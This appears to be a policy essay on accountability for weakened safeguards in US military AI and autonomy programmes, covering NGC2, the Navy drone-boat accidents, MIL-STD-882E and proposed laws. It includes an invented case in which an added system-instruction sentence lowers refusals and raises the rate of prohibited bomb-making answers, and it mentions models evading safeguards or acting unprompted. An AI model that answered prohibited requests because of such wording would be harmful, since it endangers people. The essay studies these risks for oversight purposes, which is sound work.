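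A language model also has no measure equivalent to the time left before impact. The closest is the refusal rate, which depends on who chose the requests and doesn't measure harm. Engineers can calculate whether an aircraft would have crashed without an automatic recovery, but they usually can't tell what a user would have done with an answer the model refused to give. This makes it much harder to judge whether the model intervened too early, or whether it should have intervened at all.

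An override is technically possible for some safeguards. An officer could be allowed to switch off a filter, though not a trained refusal, and the system could record each override. But copying the pilot's override without changes would be unwise, because a pilot who turns off Auto GCAS mainly risks their own life and aircraft, while someone who overrides a model's refusal to help select a target may endanger other people.

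Fixed outer limits like the X-62A's would work for some uses of language models. For example, if a model orders spare parts, ordinary software can cap its spending no matter how often the developer updates the model. A misleading intelligence summary is harder to catch this way, because a filter would have to interpret the summary's meaning, which might require another learned model.

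## Two American prototypes that ran into trouble in 2025

The X-62A's safety trips were decades old when engineers loaded the first AI agent. In 2025, the US military tested prototypes with much weaker protection in two other programmes. The Army's new battlefield network had almost no control over which users saw what, and Navy drone boats off California collided or moved without warning.

### The Army's battlefield network

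Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, replaces separate Army systems for artillery, supplies and airspace with a single network. The network lets soldiers, commanders, vehicles and sensors share data, and it supports applications, some of which use AI. In July 2025 the Army chose a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, to build a prototype for $100 million. The team also includes Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir. In the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, General James Rainey described the work as "co-developing with our industry partners".

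Anduril boasted that it had the prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the award. On 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed a memo about the prototype's security. Chiulli was its authorizing official, a role that in US government practice involves deciding whether the security risk of running a system is acceptable.

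BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report, sets out what Chiulli found. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job. The system kept no log of users' actions, so nobody could check afterwards what they had opened. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote. The system also hosted applications from other companies that the Army had not assessed for security. The Army had to treat the system as "very high risk" because an adversary might gain lasting access unnoticed.

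One of the outside applications had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code. Three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities still "requiring assessment". Some of these may be trivial, because automated code scans often list many harmless items, but nobody had yet identified which were serious.

### An outdated snapshot?

When the memo became public about four weeks later, Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot" and said the company had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing security risks, and that the Army had worked through them with the developer, according to Collins (2025).

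Palantir's statement and everything in the memo could both be true. The reported faults were in platform-wide permissions and in smaller suppliers' software, so each large company's own product could have passed its tests. The Army was supposed to assess the outside applications, but someone loaded them before it had. It is unclear whether the Army or the Anduril team made that decision.

The claim that the faults were soon fixed is plausible, since engineers can often add logs and permissions to software this new within weeks. But neither the Army nor Anduril seems to have published retest results or a list of which faults they fixed and when. Garciga's account is somewhat credible because the memo came from his own office, though he was also defending one of the Army's top priorities.

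Better evidence came in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's command-and-control modernisation, said every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it. Army Cyber Command had also assessed the system's defences over the previous year and passed its findings to the developers. During a recent test, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

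The Army has therefore probably fixed much of the problem with outside applications. The quarantine is the most convincing evidence because it actually happened. But software that detects a misbehaving application doesn't necessarily record which files a soldier opens, and none of these statements covers whether users can still see data above their clearance.

GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes the Army test command's evaluation of an exercise in January and February 2026. The command reported progress with AI applications and with sharing data with allies, but put off reviewing the system's vulnerabilities until later events. The test command may have relied on Army Cyber Command for that review, but its own evaluation can't confirm that the faults were gone five months after the memo.

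GAO also reports that the Army had rated the Anduril prototype as having "low technical risk", partly because it extended earlier work. That rating and Chiulli's could both be right, because a system can be easy to build and easy to break into. An official who saw only the low-risk rating would not have learned about the security risk.

### What the 2026 tests found

In May 2026, Anduril ran the system in Colorado with more than 2,500 devices and 40 applications under simulated cyber and electromagnetic attack, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). The article does not give the results of those attacks.

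A much larger exercise followed in July, with about 10,000 soldiers in the Mojave Desert. Most of the faults it exposed were ordinary. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that hardware overheated, connections dropped fairly often and some applications didn't show all the data soldiers needed. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets.

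Soldiers had also helped change a safeguard. An earlier version of the tablet software made them type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the vendors to let soldiers log in once, with other security controls running in the background. This change doesn't necessarily conflict with Chiulli's memo, because a system can require only one login and still restrict what each soldier sees. But an enemy who picks up a tablet after its owner has logged in might get further into the system than before. Axios reported the commanders' request, but it is unclear who weighed that risk and approved the new design.

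### The Navy's drone boats

A drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California in July 2025. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its side, rode up over the deck and crashed back into the water, according to Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) adds that the second boat appeared to continue on its course.

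A few weeks earlier, during a similar trial, a BlackSea vessel under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain fell into the water, was rescued, and declined medical attention.

Four kinds of organisation had a part in these trials.

| Organisation | Role | What Reuters' sources linked to it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackSea and Saronic | Built the boats | Onboard systems that failed to communicate properly with outside software; no company named | Declined to comment |
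| L3Harris | Supplied autonomy software for some of the boats | A paused contract worth nearly $20 million; no reason given | Said it stood behind its product's "safety, integrity and capability" |
| US Navy | Carried out the tests | Possibly some of the "human error"; nobody named | Declined to comment |
| Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology | Acquired technology for the tests | The decision to pause L3Harris's contract | Declined to comment |

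The explanation of both accidents comes from one anonymous person with direct knowledge of them. This person blamed software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. "Human error" could mean that a Navy operator sent the wrong command or that a company's engineer set up the software badly.

The communication problem is a failure of integration, which testing each product separately can easily miss. Suppose the autonomy software sends a stop command in a format the boat's computer can't read. Each would pass its own tests, and the boat would keep going. When parts of NGC2 didn't fit together, the Army could turn to Anduril, as team leader. In the boat trials, the DIU had acquired technology from several companies and the Navy was testing it, and it is unclear whether anyone was required to check that the products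 worked together before they went to sea.

The paused contract is weak evidence against L3Harris. Reuters does not report that the company's software controlled either boat in the collision, and the DIU may have had another reason for the pause. The Navy unit that buys drone boats was also under review because of a series of setbacks and might be closed. A supplier and a procurement office were facing consequences before anyone had publicly explained what went wrong.

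### Accepted risks and oversights

It is unclear whether anybody decided to test either prototype before its safeguards were ready. In *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes Chiulli's remark that there "seems to be a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight or a process. As an authorizing official, Chiulli would normally know if anyone had formally accepted the risk of hosting unassessed applications. If Chiulli could see only an apparent rush, probably nobody had. The passage doesn't identify who was rushing, but the Army wanted the system quickly and Anduril was advertising how quickly it could deliver.

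After 5 September the Army could no longer claim not to know about the system's faults. It continued with roughly monthly exercises, so its officials were knowingly using the system with whatever faults remained. This may have been sensible if they had limited the data in the system or fixed the worst problems first. A signed risk acceptance would show which faults they had considered, but none is public.

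Another early test was clearly deliberate. At an exercise late in 2025, soldiers tried software that wasn't due to be ready until January, according to The Washington Times (2025). They knew it was unfinished, so they could allow for that. The division met 11 of its 13 critical objectives, and its commander was content with the result.

Even a deliberate decision to skip a safeguard may leave little trace. In an audit concerning satellite software, the DoD Inspector General (2024) found that Pentagon guidance let programme managers tailor software security checks. If they left out a check, they did not have to record the risk they were accepting in the programme's protection plan. If NGC2's managers worked under the same guidance, one of them could have knowingly skipped a security assessment, and the plan might not have shown whether it was skipped on purpose or forgotten.

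Less is known about the decisions behind the boat trials. A Pentagon spokesperson described the trials as part of a "competitive and iterative approach, between operators and industry", which suggests that everyone expected to revise the boats. The statement doesn't show whether anyone had approved towing a boat whose engine could still respond to commands. One precaution would have been a switch on the boat to disconnect the engine. The testers may have considered this and accepted the risk because a switch didn't seem worth the trouble, or they may have mistakenly assumed that the software was off. The test plan or the crew's briefing notes might show which, but the Navy has not released them.

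### The case for failing early

General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's acting chief of staff, told reporters at the desert exercise, "We're gonna have some failures out here in the desert, and that's good." He added that the Army would walk away from products that did not perform as advertised. His argument is a good one for a fault like an overheating radio, which does much less harm if it is discovered in California than in a war. The exercise also seems to have influenced what the Army will buy, since officials said some of the hardware might not go to other units.

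Dan Driscoll, then secretary of the Army, went further and argued that moving too slowly was the biggest risk to national security. Delay does carry risks. Anduril reported that, in a live-fire exercise in Colorado, howitzer crews using the new system fired in seconds while crews with the old equipment faced delays. This is the company's own account, but pilots died while engineers were still testing the F-16's ground-collision system, which shows that waiting can be deadly.

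Still, failing early is useful only if the failure does limited harm and somebody records it well enough for engineers to fix the cause. The drone-boat collision did limited harm because neither boat had a crew. The towing accident is much harder to defend because it could have killed the captain. The videos and any internal Navy reports may have helped the companies improve their boats, but "software failures and human error" is too vague an explanation to help anyone else who builds or tows such boats much.

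The potential harm from a flaw in NGC2 was harder to contain than the harm from a flaw in a boat. Only a small part of the Army was using the prototype in September 2025, but if it held real classified information, a leak would have done as much damage as one from a finished system. An undetected intruder might also have kept access as the Army expanded the system.

The missing log weakens the Army's case further. If the clerk had opened secret files during an exercise, the exercise would have appeared to go well and the engineers would have learned nothing. A prototype can reasonably do without many safeguards, but it should have at least a crude log from the first day it holds sensitive data.

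### When a prototype becomes the real system

The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), published in June, described NGC2 as moving "from prototyping to delivery". On 29 July the Army announced that the prototype phase was over and that it was ready to expand the system. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), the commander of the division that had tested the system called it "functional but not optimized", and the Army's head of acquisition spoke of "speed and acceptable risk" without listing the risks.

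In September, III Armored Corps became the first unit to replace an older network with NGC2 through the Army's new fielding process (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). At the end of that month, the Army awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). The first stage extends NGC2 to I Corps, which commands Army units across the Pacific.

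The handover at III Armored Corps matters more for safety than the announcements or the contract. In the Colorado exercise, crews with old equipment worked alongside those with the new system, but a unit that has given up its old network can't go back to it if the new one fails or an intruder gets in. The corps is receiving only the basic layers of NGC2, which may be the best tested, but the system's prototype status no longer excuses a fault in those layers.

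The label could otherwise last indefinitely. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division commander, told Axios that the system is "never going to be done". Constant revision is normal for modern software, but it lets a company dismiss any critical report as outdated. To reply convincingly, the company would need to name the version that fixed each fault and the test that confirmed the fix.

The Army will soon have another chance to show that it can control outside applications. It is paying nine more companies a total of $93.6 million over one year to write software for NGC2, according to Military Times' *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026). Congress also exerted some influence by holding back half of NGC2's funding in the final defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2026 until the Army provided more information, as Defense Daily's *Lawmakers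 Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding* reports. GAO's two recommendations in August 2026 were about the schedule and the total cost, not security. The commander of I Corps hopes to have the system throughout his formation by the end of fiscal year 2027, but told reporters that this depends on resources (Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

The Navy's boats show that one part of a system can be a product while another is still a prototype. By August 2025 the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month. But the tests suggest that the link between the boats and outside autonomy software was still experimental, though a captain towing one could easily have taken it for a finished product.

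The DIU handled a later drone boat more formally. According to MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test*, the DIU wrote a memo to the shipbuilder HII stating that HII's prototype had met its key technical goals, which supported a possible move to production. Two of the boats had been tested at sea, including in government-led assessments and in degraded conditions. The passages HII chose to quote describe what the boat can do. The Marines who may use it would also want to know which faults the testers found and whether any remain.

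Some in naval circles want to take prototypes out of the test range sooner. The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026) argues that the Navy should routinely experiment during operations. Seven companies began testing uncrewed vessels at sea that summer, and in October a medium-sized drone vessel, of a different class from the 2025 boats, was on its first deployment (Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*). Operations can reveal problems that a planned test would miss. But a commander who takes a prototype to sea should have the testers' list of unresolved faults before leaving port, because the crews of nearby ships have not agreed to take part in an experiment.

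## What records would show who made which safety decision

The US military already has a standard for recording hazards and who accepted the remaining risks. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, covers hardware and software from design to disposal. Under it, the government and its contractor keep a shared hazard log, rate each hazard, reduce the risk where they can, and ask a named official to accept the rest.

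### How a hazard gets a signature

Assessors rate each hazard for severity and probability, which together determine the level of risk. A hazard that could kill someone or cause a loss of $10 million or more is Catastrophic, while one that could injure someone badly enough to miss a day of work is Marginal. Probability ranges from Frequent down to Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million.

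| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Under the Pentagon's acquisition policy, a risk's level determines who must decide whether to accept it. A programme manager can accept a Low or Medium risk. A Serious risk goes to the executive above the programme manager, and a High risk goes to the service's top acquisition official. Before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, a user representative of equivalent rank must formally agree. During a test, this representative comes from the command whose people would be in danger, so that command can block a risk it finds unacceptable.

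The Air Force has called the executives in the middle of this chain portfolio acquisition executives since 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026). The U.S. Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives portfolio acquisition executives more power, including authority to "quickly adjust system features to deliver on time and under budget". The same person may therefore want to loosen a safeguard to meet a deadline and have the power to accept the resulting risk. The user representative's agreement is a useful check, provided the representative isn't working to the same deadline.

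The 2012 edition of MIL-STD-882E still appears to be in force with one amendment, Change 1, which the Pentagon issued in September 2023 as part of a plan to reduce civilian harm. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reports that a working group had listed 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024, but a new edition still needed approval. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the amended version as the most current. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a set of safety rules dated 1 May, also cites it.

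It is less clear how far the Pentagon's guidance on AI still applies to new projects, since the AI strategy of January 2026 calls for shorter evaluation and certification. The CDAO's 2023 Responsible AI Toolkit is a voluntary collection of questions and tools for assessing an AI project's risks. For testing, the department issued a general instruction in November 2020, which appears in DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, and a manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. A project team that wants to rely on any of these documents would be wise to copy the parts it needs into the contract.

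### What the hazard log leaves out

Under MIL-STD-882E, the log must list each hazard, the accidents it could cause, its risk ratings, the possible precautions, the ones chosen, the evidence that those work, and every acceptance of risk. The government must also keep a description of the exact system that an official accepted for as long as the system exists. The Army's battlefield network would have been much easier to judge if its memo, fixes and retests had been in a public log like this.

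The required entries do not include who proposed removing a precaution, why the mission required its removal, or who objected. If a military unit asked a developer to make an AI system refuse fewer requests and the developer did so, the log might show only that a hazard had moved from Medium to Serious.

The standard also defines an accident as unintentional death, injury or illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. Harm from wrong advice about truck brakes fits this definition. A model that helps an officer collect information about Americans without authority does not, because it causes no injury or damage. A strike on the wrong people is harder to classify, because the commander meant to strike somebody. Given its purpose, Change 1 may help with such deaths, but not with surveillance.

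Another limit is that the standard applies to a company only when a solicitation or contract calls for it, so the parties to a prototype agreement can probably leave it out.

One part of the standard suits language models surprisingly well. It ranks precautions by how effective they usually are:

1. choose a design without the hazard;
2. alter the design to reduce the risk;
3. add a protective feature or device;
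4. add a warning;
5. rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

A filter that blocks bomb-making instructions is a protective feature. If the developer removes it and the command promises that only trained staff will use the model, they have replaced a protective feature with procedures and training. For hazards that could kill, the standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone. An official who saw the change described this way might ask for a new protective feature, such as software that flags unusual requests for review.

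### A minimum decision record

Each change to a safeguard needs its own entry, which could go in the hazard log. The invented example below concerns a school that teaches soldiers to find roadside bombs and keeps getting refusals from the AI system.

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model explains how to build a bomb to someone who should not have that information |
| Proposed change | Add a sentence to the system instructions saying that users are authorised bomb-detection instructors |
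| Proposer | The school's chief instructor asked for fewer refusals on 2 March; an engineer at the developer proposed the new sentence |
| Mission reason | Instructors cannot get answers about where insurgents hide bombs |
| Exact versions | Model 7.2, system instructions 15, output filter 3.1 |
| Test set | 300 requests the model should answer, written by instructors; 500 it should decline, written by a government test team |
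| Results, with 95 percent confidence intervals | Refusals of proper requests fell from 62 percent (56 to 67) to 11 percent (8 to 15); answers to prohibited requests rose from 2 percent (1.1 to 3.6) to 3 percent (1.8 to 4.9) |
| Objections | The developer's safety lead warned that students might borrow an instructor's account; the school agreed to limit the change to 40 named accounts |
| Approving official | The portfolio executive, on 20 March, after reading the full results; the training command agreed in writing |
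| Residual risk | Some prohibited requests will get answers; severity Catastrophic, probability Remote, so the risk is Serious |
| Events that force a retest | A new model, new instructions or a new filter; more than 40 accounts; any report of a bomb-making answer |

The entry for the proposer lists two people because the instructor described a problem and the engineer chose a solution. A note making this distinction in April 1999 could have shown who first suggested shortening the Combat Arms earplug. The record also needs entries for rejected proposals, such as the demand for "minimal refusal rates" that OpenAI says it refused.

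A version number is only useful if it always refers to the same model. A developer can protect against mistakes by also recording a hash, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. If the government can reach the model only through the developer's servers, it can't check the hash, but it could send the model the same fifty requests every morning and investigate if the pattern of answers suddenly changed.

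The approval in the example lists what the executive read. Three organisations approved the Nimrod's safety case, but at least one did so without reading the manufacturer's reports. An official who has seen only a summary of the test results should say so in the approval, so that the next official knows not to treat the signature as a second check.

The residual risk is the hardest entry to fill in honestly, because a test result doesn't translate directly into the standard's levels of probability. Suppose the 40 accounts send the model 20 prohibited requests a year in total, and it answers 3 percent of them. That is about three answers every five years. Whether one of those leads to a death depends on who asked and what they do next, which the test can't measure, so one assessor might reasonably choose Remote and another Improbable.

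If the assessor rates the probability as Improbable, the risk rating falls from Serious to Medium, so the programme manager can accept the risk alone and the training command loses its veto. The entry should therefore include the reasoning behind the probability rating, and someone other than the programme manager should choose it.

### Two changes that are worse together

Suppose that in April, the developer releases model 7.3, which follows system instructions more closely than 7.2 did. Most customers are glad. But the school's system instructions say that users are authorised to ask about bombs, and 7.3 takes this much more literally than 7.2 did. The rates below, also invented, show how often the model wrongly answers a prohibited request in a test of 500.

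| | Old instructions | New instructions, which reduce refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Model 7.2 | 2 percent (10 answers) | 3 percent (15 answers) |
| Model 7.3 | 4 percent (20 answers) | 9 percent (45 answers) |

The new instructions add 1 percentage point on their own, and the new model adds 2. If the effects simply added up, the combination would answer 5 percent of prohibited requests. It answers 9 percent. The difference is the interaction:

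9 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 4 percentage points

These 4 points belong to neither change alone. Each rate comes from a sample, so the interaction is uncertain too. If each of the four tests used its own random sample of requests, the standard error is

√[(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.96 + 0.09 × 0.91) / 500] ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 7.6 points, so there probably is an interaction, but it could be small or very large.

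The size of the unexpected increase also depends on how one expects the two changes to combine. If each change multiplies the rate instead of adding to it, the new instructions raise it by half and the new model doubles it, so together they should produce a rate of 6 percent. These samples would be too small to distinguish 6 percent from 9 with any confidence. Either way, the school's current model answered 9 percent of prohibited requests in testing, up from 2 percent, and that rise is far too large to be chance.

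Testing each change separately would miss this. The government tested its new instructions on model 7.2 and measured a rise in wrong answers of 1 percentage point, with a standard error of about 1 point. The developer tested model 7.3 with its ordinary instructions and measured a rise of 2 points, which could also just about be chance. If the school allowed wrong answers to at most 5 percent of prohibited requests, both changes would pass. Testing each change on 50,000 requests would not have helped, because it would only have measured the 3 and 4 percent error rates more precisely.

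A simple before-and-after comparison can make the wrong party look responsible. At the school, the instructions changed before the model did. The rate rose from 3 to 9 percent when the developer's update arrived, so the developer seems to have caused 6 points of the 7-point increase. If the same two changes had come in the opposite order, the rate would have risen from 4 to 9 percent when the school got its new instructions, and the government would seem to have caused 5 of the 7 points.

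The record should therefore name whoever approved running the new model with the new instructions. The chief instructor asked for fewer refusals from model 7.2, and the developer improved its model for thousands of customers. Neither decided to run model 7.3 with the new instructions. Perhaps an administrator did, by installing the update on the school's network as routine maintenance. The invented record requires a retest when the model changes, so an investigator could ask who was supposed to run the retest and who released the model without it. If nobody had written down that requirement, the administrator could fairly say that both changes had already passed.

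Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten optional changes produce 1,024. But users only use the released combination, and testing it takes one run of 500 requests. The team needs the other three results only if that run goes badly and it wants to know why.

### Who should run the tests

The developer knows its model best and can test it quickly, but it wants to sell the model and could, even unintentionally, tune it to the questions in a familiar test. The unit that asked for the change wants it approved. An independent government team is therefore the best choice to test the model on at least the prohibited requests. The team should keep some of these requests secret from the developer and replace them from time to time.

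Finding enough reviewers is difficult because the Pentagon halved its operational test office in 2025. If a reviewer needs two minutes to judge each answer, 500 answers would take about 17 hours. If eight companies each released a new model every month, checking the answers to one set of 500 requests for every release would take about 1,600 hours a year, close to a full-time job. That would cover a single use, such as bomb-detection training, so twenty uses would need about twenty people.

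Software can score most of the answers, so reviewers could concentrate on the ones it marks as dangerous and a sample of the rest. But someone still has to write good requests for each use, and the best people to do that are experienced soldiers and analysts who have other jobs. With limited staff, the test office would do better to test a few dangerous uses thoroughly than to approve everything based on developers' summaries.

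A test team might also get early access to new models. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The scheme covers models above a classified threshold for cyber capability, so it may leave out some that the military uses. Early access alone also would not reveal the school's problem, because a team that tested model 7.3 as the developer supplied it would find the 4 percent rate, and would find the 9 percent rate only after loading the school's own instructions.

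### Who can see the results later

Under MIL-STD-882E, the government gets "government purpose rights" to everything in the hazard log and to the studies, test data and notes that a contractor produces for the log under the contract. The government can use and share this material for its own purposes, but not commercially. These rights probably don't cover tests that a developer ran on its public model before the contract began. A contract for a language model should therefore list the earlier results that the government needs.

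Congress may strengthen the government's position through a measure aimed at repairing equipment, not at AI. Field (2026) reports in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill both make government purpose rights the default. The Senate version doesn't settle how the rights would reach commercial suppliers and subcontractors. This could be a serious gap for AI, because the Army might buy a system from an integrator and get the integrator's test results, while the developer of the model inside the system keeps its own results.

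The records must also include the model itself. A government can store a helicopter's design documents for forty years, but a developer may delete a model a few months after replacing it. Investigators could then read the old test results but not repeat the tests or try new questions. The contract could require the developer to keep every approved version in working order or to leave an encrypted copy with a third party.

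The mission reason for a decision and the test requests may be classified, since a list of what analysts ask can reveal what they are working on. Version numbers, dates, counts of right and wrong answers, and the names of the offices that signed usually don't need to be classified. If the parties keep these in a separate unclassified part of the record, the developer's uncleared engineers can see that something went wrong, and an outside auditor can see who approved the system.

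Inspectors and courts would need both the classified and unclassified parts of the record. The Pentagon's inspector general and GAO have staff with security clearances, but some companies new to government work are exempt from the rule that lets GAO examine the records of a prototype agreement. The Pentagon could fix this by writing the right into each agreement. In a lawsuit, the government can try to withhold secret evidence, and an injured soldier's lawyers might then see only the unclassified part. They would at least learn from it whether anyone had approved the combination of model and instructions that the soldier was using.

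The government and the developer should each hold a complete copy of the records, and anyone correcting an entry should add a new one and leave the original in place. Otherwise, after an accident, one side could hold the only copy and edit it freely.

### What Congress and the Pentagon proposed in autumn 2026

A bill from senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon much more about their models. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that the bill was introduced on 29 September. The bill covers companies that have or seek AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. An integrator could therefore be covered because of the model it buys.

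According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, these companies would have to report information including who can access a model's weights, suspected security incidents, past evasions of safeguards, and actions that a model took without prompting. Companies would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour once they knew it was material. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

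The seven-day rule would be valuable because it would give officials specific warnings about a model already in use. But companies would send these reports to the Pentagon, and in the school's case the developer may not know that the government changed the instructions, in which case it would have nothing to report. A model that changes monthly could also go through three versions between certifications.

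Banks seems to care most about spies. In a letter to the Pentagon in October, reported in IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, he warned that an employee at an AI company could steal a model or plant a back door in it. A text submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance on such threats. Gillibrand's interest is broader. Her earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), concerns "secure and accountable use" of AI by the Pentagon, and the notification system in her new bill with Banks reportedly grew out of it. The new bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and would still have to pass both chambers.

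Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act, introduced in June, comes closer to requiring decision records. According to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*, it would make the Pentagon document how people made decisions and selected targets, and review a weapon system again after a significant change to its AI. A similar rule could have forced a retest at the school, but the bill covers weapons and the use of force. Someone would also have to decide whether one new sentence in the system instructions counts as a significant change.

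*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October on buying politically neutral AI. The memo has three attachments: a form for choosing what a vendor must disclose, template wording for the invitation to bid, and template wording for the contract. The questions officials may ask about training and safeguards should cover much of a model's filtering and tuning. According to one attachment, a vendor further from the original developer will usually have less information to give. The school would face this problem if it bought its model through an integrator.

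Because the templates concern neutrality, a vendor could comply fully without revealing how often its model answers questions about bombs. Still, the templates' procedure for handling violations would work well for safety. MeriTalk reports that an official sends written notice of a suspect output, the contractor has 15 business days to respond, and failure to correct a violation can count as a breach of contract. Three weeks is a reasonable time to explain a biased answer about history, but for a model that is giving out bomb-making instructions, the contract would need a much shorter deadline and a way to switch the model off in the meantime. The department has set no date by which all its components must adopt the templates.

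### Urgent work and defensive writing

Commanders may object that records slow urgent work. If a filter stops medics from getting an answer about a nerve agent during an attack, nobody should have to fill in eleven entries before switching it off. An emergency rule would be enough for a safeguard that can be switched off and on again. The officer would switch off the filter, and the software would store the time, the versions and a one-line reason. The filter would come back on after three days unless an official approved the change.

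Most requests are less urgent than this, and most of the delay would come from testing. Software can fill in the versions, dates and results, which leaves people to write perhaps half a page. An official may sometimes have good reason to skip the test as well. The results entry should then say "not tested", so that it's clear the official accepted an unmeasured risk and the next person doesn't assume that somebody checked.

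The harder problem is that people will write to protect themselves. An engineer who fears blame might list forty hazards for every update, and officials would learn to ignore the list, much as pilots tuned out the old ground warnings. To prevent this, an objector should state the version, the expected harm, and a test that could prove the objection wrong. The safety lead's warning about borrowed accounts is a good one because the school could act on it. The approving official should be able to send back an objection as vague as "The model may produce unsafe content."

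Fear can also keep people quiet. A company's lawyers may tell engineers to raise doubts by phone, because a written doubt can end up in front of a jury. US law partly counteracts this, since a supplier that keeps a known danger from the government can lose the government contractor defense. Engineers who fear for their jobs and captains who object to a general's request have less protection. The HALO Act would give people a confidential channel for reporting AI safety concerns. US military accident investigators can already promise some witnesses that nobody will use their statements to discipline them.

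Such promises should cover what people tell investigators after an accident but not the decision record, or only the investigators could use the record. Some people would therefore still leave their doubts out of it. But self-protection also gives officials a reason to keep good records. A portfolio executive who expects questions after an accident will want to show which results they read and whose warning they acted on, and will be reluctant to sign for a combination that nobody has tested.

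## Competing rules for dividing responsibility

A complete decision record would show who proposed a weaker safeguard, who tested it and who approved it. Two people could agree about every entry and still disagree about who should answer for the harm that followed. Four rules have serious supporters:

1. The government answers for every risk it accepts, because only the government has public authority to use force.
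2. The developer keeps some duties whatever the contract says: to disclose hazards it knows about, to test competently, and to refuse uses that the system can't support.
3. Responsibility follows each decision, to whoever had the knowledge and the power to choose otherwise.
4. The government and the developer each answer in full to the people harmed, then settle their shares between themselves.

### Too many people, or nobody at all

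So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that blaming the person at the top ignores how little a senior official may know about what subordinates do, while blaming the whole organisation lets careless members avoid individual blame and is unfair to anyone who objected.

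Thompson preferred to judge each person separately by asking whether they contributed to the outcome and whether they had a good excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. Ignorance is a good excuse only if the person couldn't reasonably have avoided it. The officials who approved the Nimrod's safety case didn't know about the hot-air duct, but they could have read the manufacturer's reports.

We normally blame a machine's maker or operator because they can predict and control what it does. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that a machine that learns may behave in ways nobody could have predicted, and that blaming anyone for this behaviour would be unjust. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that programmers can't fairly answer for choices they couldn't foresee, especially if they warned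 the army about this. The commander can't fairly answer for them either, because he didn't control the choice, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because someone must be able to answer for deaths in war.

One reply is that people can foresee a risk without foreseeing the particular accident. A zookeeper who leaves the tiger's cage open doesn't know which visitor it will attack, but is still to blame. Similarly, officials who buy an unpredictable weapon choose to run the risk. Procurement involves several human choices. According to a notice published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, for a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute side event at UN talks in March 2026, this is the phase when buyers specify how people will interact with a weapon, carry out legal reviews and seek assurance about it.

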